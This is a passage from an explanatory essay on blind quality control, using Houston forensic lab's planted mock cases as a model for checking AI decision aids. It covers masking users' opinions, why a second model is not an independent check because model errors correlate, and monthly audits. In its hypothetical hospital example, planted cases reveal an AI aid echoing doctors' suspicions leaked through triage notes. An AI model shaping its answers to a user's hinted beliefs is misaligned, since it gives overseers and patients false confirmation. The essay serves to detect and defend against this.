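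Accredited laboratories have to give their examiners proficiency tests, but examiners usually know when they are taking one. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Quality Manual* (2025) adds blind quality control, which uses mock cases that look like normal ones. The mock cases continue all year, unlike the one-off planted tests described earlier.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) explain in *Blind testing in firearms* how the centre does this. Staff in a separate quality division fire guns that the police are about to destroy, or guns from their own collections, and package the bullets like police evidence. They can mark each item with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so they can trace it later. The firearms section receives about one mock case a month, about 5% of its output. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, such a programme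 needs case managers who stand between the analysts and the people requesting tests. Analysts who could contact the requester directly would soon find out that the case was a mock one.

Analysts usually don't recognise the disguised samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts recognised only 51 of the 901 blind samples they completed between 2015 and 2018.

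In 51 firearms cases up to June 2021, examiners made no wrong identifications and no wrong eliminations. But they called 74% of the 143 comparisons between different guns inconclusive, which the centre counts as satisfactory, and gave a definite answer in only about 37. Even if those 37 were independent, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. Each result was also the agreed opinion of two examiners, so it is weak evidence of how accurate either would be alone.

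Planted cases can also expose weaknesses outside the examiner's judgement. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, summarises a study of 376 fingerprints that Houston planted in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, and they missed the right person only twice when the search software listed him. But they found no match for 41% of the prints, although the source was in the database. The software had put the right person in its top ten only 41.7% of the time. A test that gave examiners two prints to compare would not have revealed this weakness in the software.

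Examiners may behave differently when they recognise a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 reanalysis in which Houston's firearms examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" when they had spotted a mock case. Only three of the 11 examiners had spotted any, and the journal that published the reanalysis is investigating concerns about it. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. Houston encourages examiners to report their suspicions. An examiner who correctly spots a mock case gets a gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a mock one pays the director a dollar.

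These results show how Houston performs, but there was no comparison laboratory without planted cases, so they can't show whether the programme reduces errors.

### The same steps with an AI aid

An organisation can combine these procedures for a language model or a risk score as follows.

1. A case manager, or software that follows written rules, prepares a file with the evidence and without the user's opinion.
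2. The user reads the evidence and records a probability, which she can't edit afterwards.
3. The aid answers a fixed, neutral question about the file, in a new session with no memory of earlier ones.
4. The user sees the aid's answer and gives her final judgement. If she has changed her mind, she records why.
5. If her first judgement and the aid's answer disagree, a reviewer who knows neither answer judges the file. The reviewer then reads both opinions in the same format, without knowing which came from the aid, and decides.

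The reviewer should also receive a random sample of cases where the user and the aid agreed. Otherwise she will know that every case she sees is disputed, and nobody will catch mistakes that the user and the aid share. In an emergency, the user can take a few seconds to record a probability, then act and leave the review for later.

This is close to the tie-breaking rule that Berger tested. It takes more staff time than letting people chat with the aid, so an organisation might use it for all decisions where a mistake would be serious and for only a sample of the rest.

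### Deciding what the aid should know

Krane and colleagues wanted analysts to have some context, such as the surface under a bloodstain, which can determine how a laboratory should extract the DNA. An AI decision aid also needs context, but it is difficult to separate that context from its users' opinions.

An aid needs facts that change what the evidence should look like if the claim is true or false, but it can do without facts that only change how likely the claim was to begin with. A past operation can explain a scar on a scan, so a model reading the scan should be given that history. The referring doctor's hunch that the patient has cancer doesn't change how a tumour looks, so the model can do without it. Some facts do both, such as age, which affects how healthy tissue looks and how common cancer is. The aid should get the patient's age, but the user has to know that its answer already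 takes age into account, or she may count it twice.

Users shouldn't make these choices case by case, because their beliefs will influence what they include. Experts in the field can write the list beforehand, and the case manager can apply it. Fingerprint examiners may soon have such guidance. In May 2025, an OSAC bulletin announced a draft report on which information is relevant to analysing and comparing prints.

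The fixed question should be a standard list of findings to check, because a question like "Is there a clot?" reveals what the doctor fears. The evaluator can check for other leaks by using another model to predict the user's opinion from the prepared file. The model will often be right because the evidence supports that opinion, so the evaluator should look mainly at cases where the user was wrong. If the model often predicts those opinions too, the file may still contain hints of what the user believed.

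Masking can hide good evidence from the aid. A nurse may suspect an infection because a patient's skin has turned grey and he has stopped making jokes. If the aid never receives these observations, it can't use them or point out a flaw in her reasoning. The case manager can keep her observations in the file and remove only her conclusion, but her choice of what to write down will still reflect what she suspects.

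A better solution is to show the aid her reasons in a second step. Suppose the aid puts the chance of infection at 30% from the file alone and at 65% after reading what she thinks and why. Her reasons have multiplied the odds by about 4.3. If they are good, 65% may be the better figure to act on, but only the 30% was formed without her opinion, so the record should keep both.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

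Another run of the model, or a run of a different model, may not be an adequate substitute for the human reviewer. Running the same model twice is like asking the second Rhode Island examiner to recheck a match he had already verified.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers from one model to each of many graduate-level science questions. For GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in about three quarters of the tests, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Current models get many more such questions right, but repeated runs of one model still share the same training and misconceptions, so their agreement shows how stable an answer is rather than whether it is true.

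Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key, but that can't easily explain why models from the same developer share more of them.

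Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many models someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been. People share mistakes too, but less. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six votes, though the answer key was itself a majority vote of people.

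A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why choosing a model from another family doesn't solve the problem. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

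p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one test, which used readings of the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce shared mistakes from 4.2% to 3.3%, still more than three times the 1% expected from independent models. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared mistakes to 2.0%. In the actual data, pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to shared mistakes because the models' error rates varied so much.

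Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no answer key. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one will pass, so the check finds only some shared errors.

A second model can still be useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong. Running another laboratory test or having someone examine the patient is usually better for confirmation, since either can supply evidence that wasn't in the file.

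### Figures to keep every month

Three figures are worth keeping: how often the aid agrees with the user at each strength of evidence, how often each is right when they disagree, and how well the aid does on planted cases. All three should use the user's first judgement, because the aid may have influenced her final one.

If the user and the aid judge a case separately, they should agree most often when the evidence is clear. If they agree just as often when the evidence is weak, the aid may be getting its answer from the user. Someone who has seen neither judgement should grade the strength of the evidence.

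In a hypothetical hospital, doctors and an AI aid judge whether each of 600 patients has a certain infection. Every patient has a slow but reliable laboratory test, so the hospital eventually learns who was infected. These are the results for one month.

| Evidence in the file | Cases | Aid agreed | Doctor right when aid agreed | Doctor right when aid disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 282 (94%) | 276 of 282 (98%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
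| Moderate | 200 | 160 (80%) | 144 of 160 (90%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Weak | 100 | 92 (92%) | 64 of 92 (70%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| All | 600 | 534 (89%) | 484 of 534 (91%) | 37 of 66 (56%) |

The aid's disagreement was a valuable warning when the evidence was strong or moderate, but not when it was weak. With weak evidence, agreement rose back to 92%, and doctors were no more likely to be right when the aid agreed with them than when it disagreed. The bottom row does not show this exception, since it gives only the overall figures, with doctors right 91% of the time when the aid agreed and 56% when it disagreed.

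In the weak cases, the doctors were right 70% of the time and the aid 66%. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed in only about 56% of cases. The same misleading symptoms might have led both to the same wrong answers, and eight disagreements are too few to show whether the doctors or the aid is usually right when they differ. The hospital therefore needs its planted cases to find out why the two agreed so often.

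That month the quality team had also planted 30 old cases under new names, all with weak evidence and known answers. Each had a new triage note, which hinted that the doctor suspected the right answer in 15 cases and the wrong answer in the other 15. The aid was right in 13 of the cases with correct hints and 6 of those with wrong hints. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about one time in 50. By the formula used earlier for misled operators, the aid followed the hint in roughly half of these cases.

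Triage notes had stayed in the file because they record symptoms, but doctors had also been writing their suspicions in them. When the other evidence was weak, the aid had little else to use. The hospital can replace the notes with a plain list of observations and rerun the aid on the same 30 cases, since it doesn't retain them. Until the gap closes, the hospital should stop showing doctors the aid's answers when the evidence is weak.
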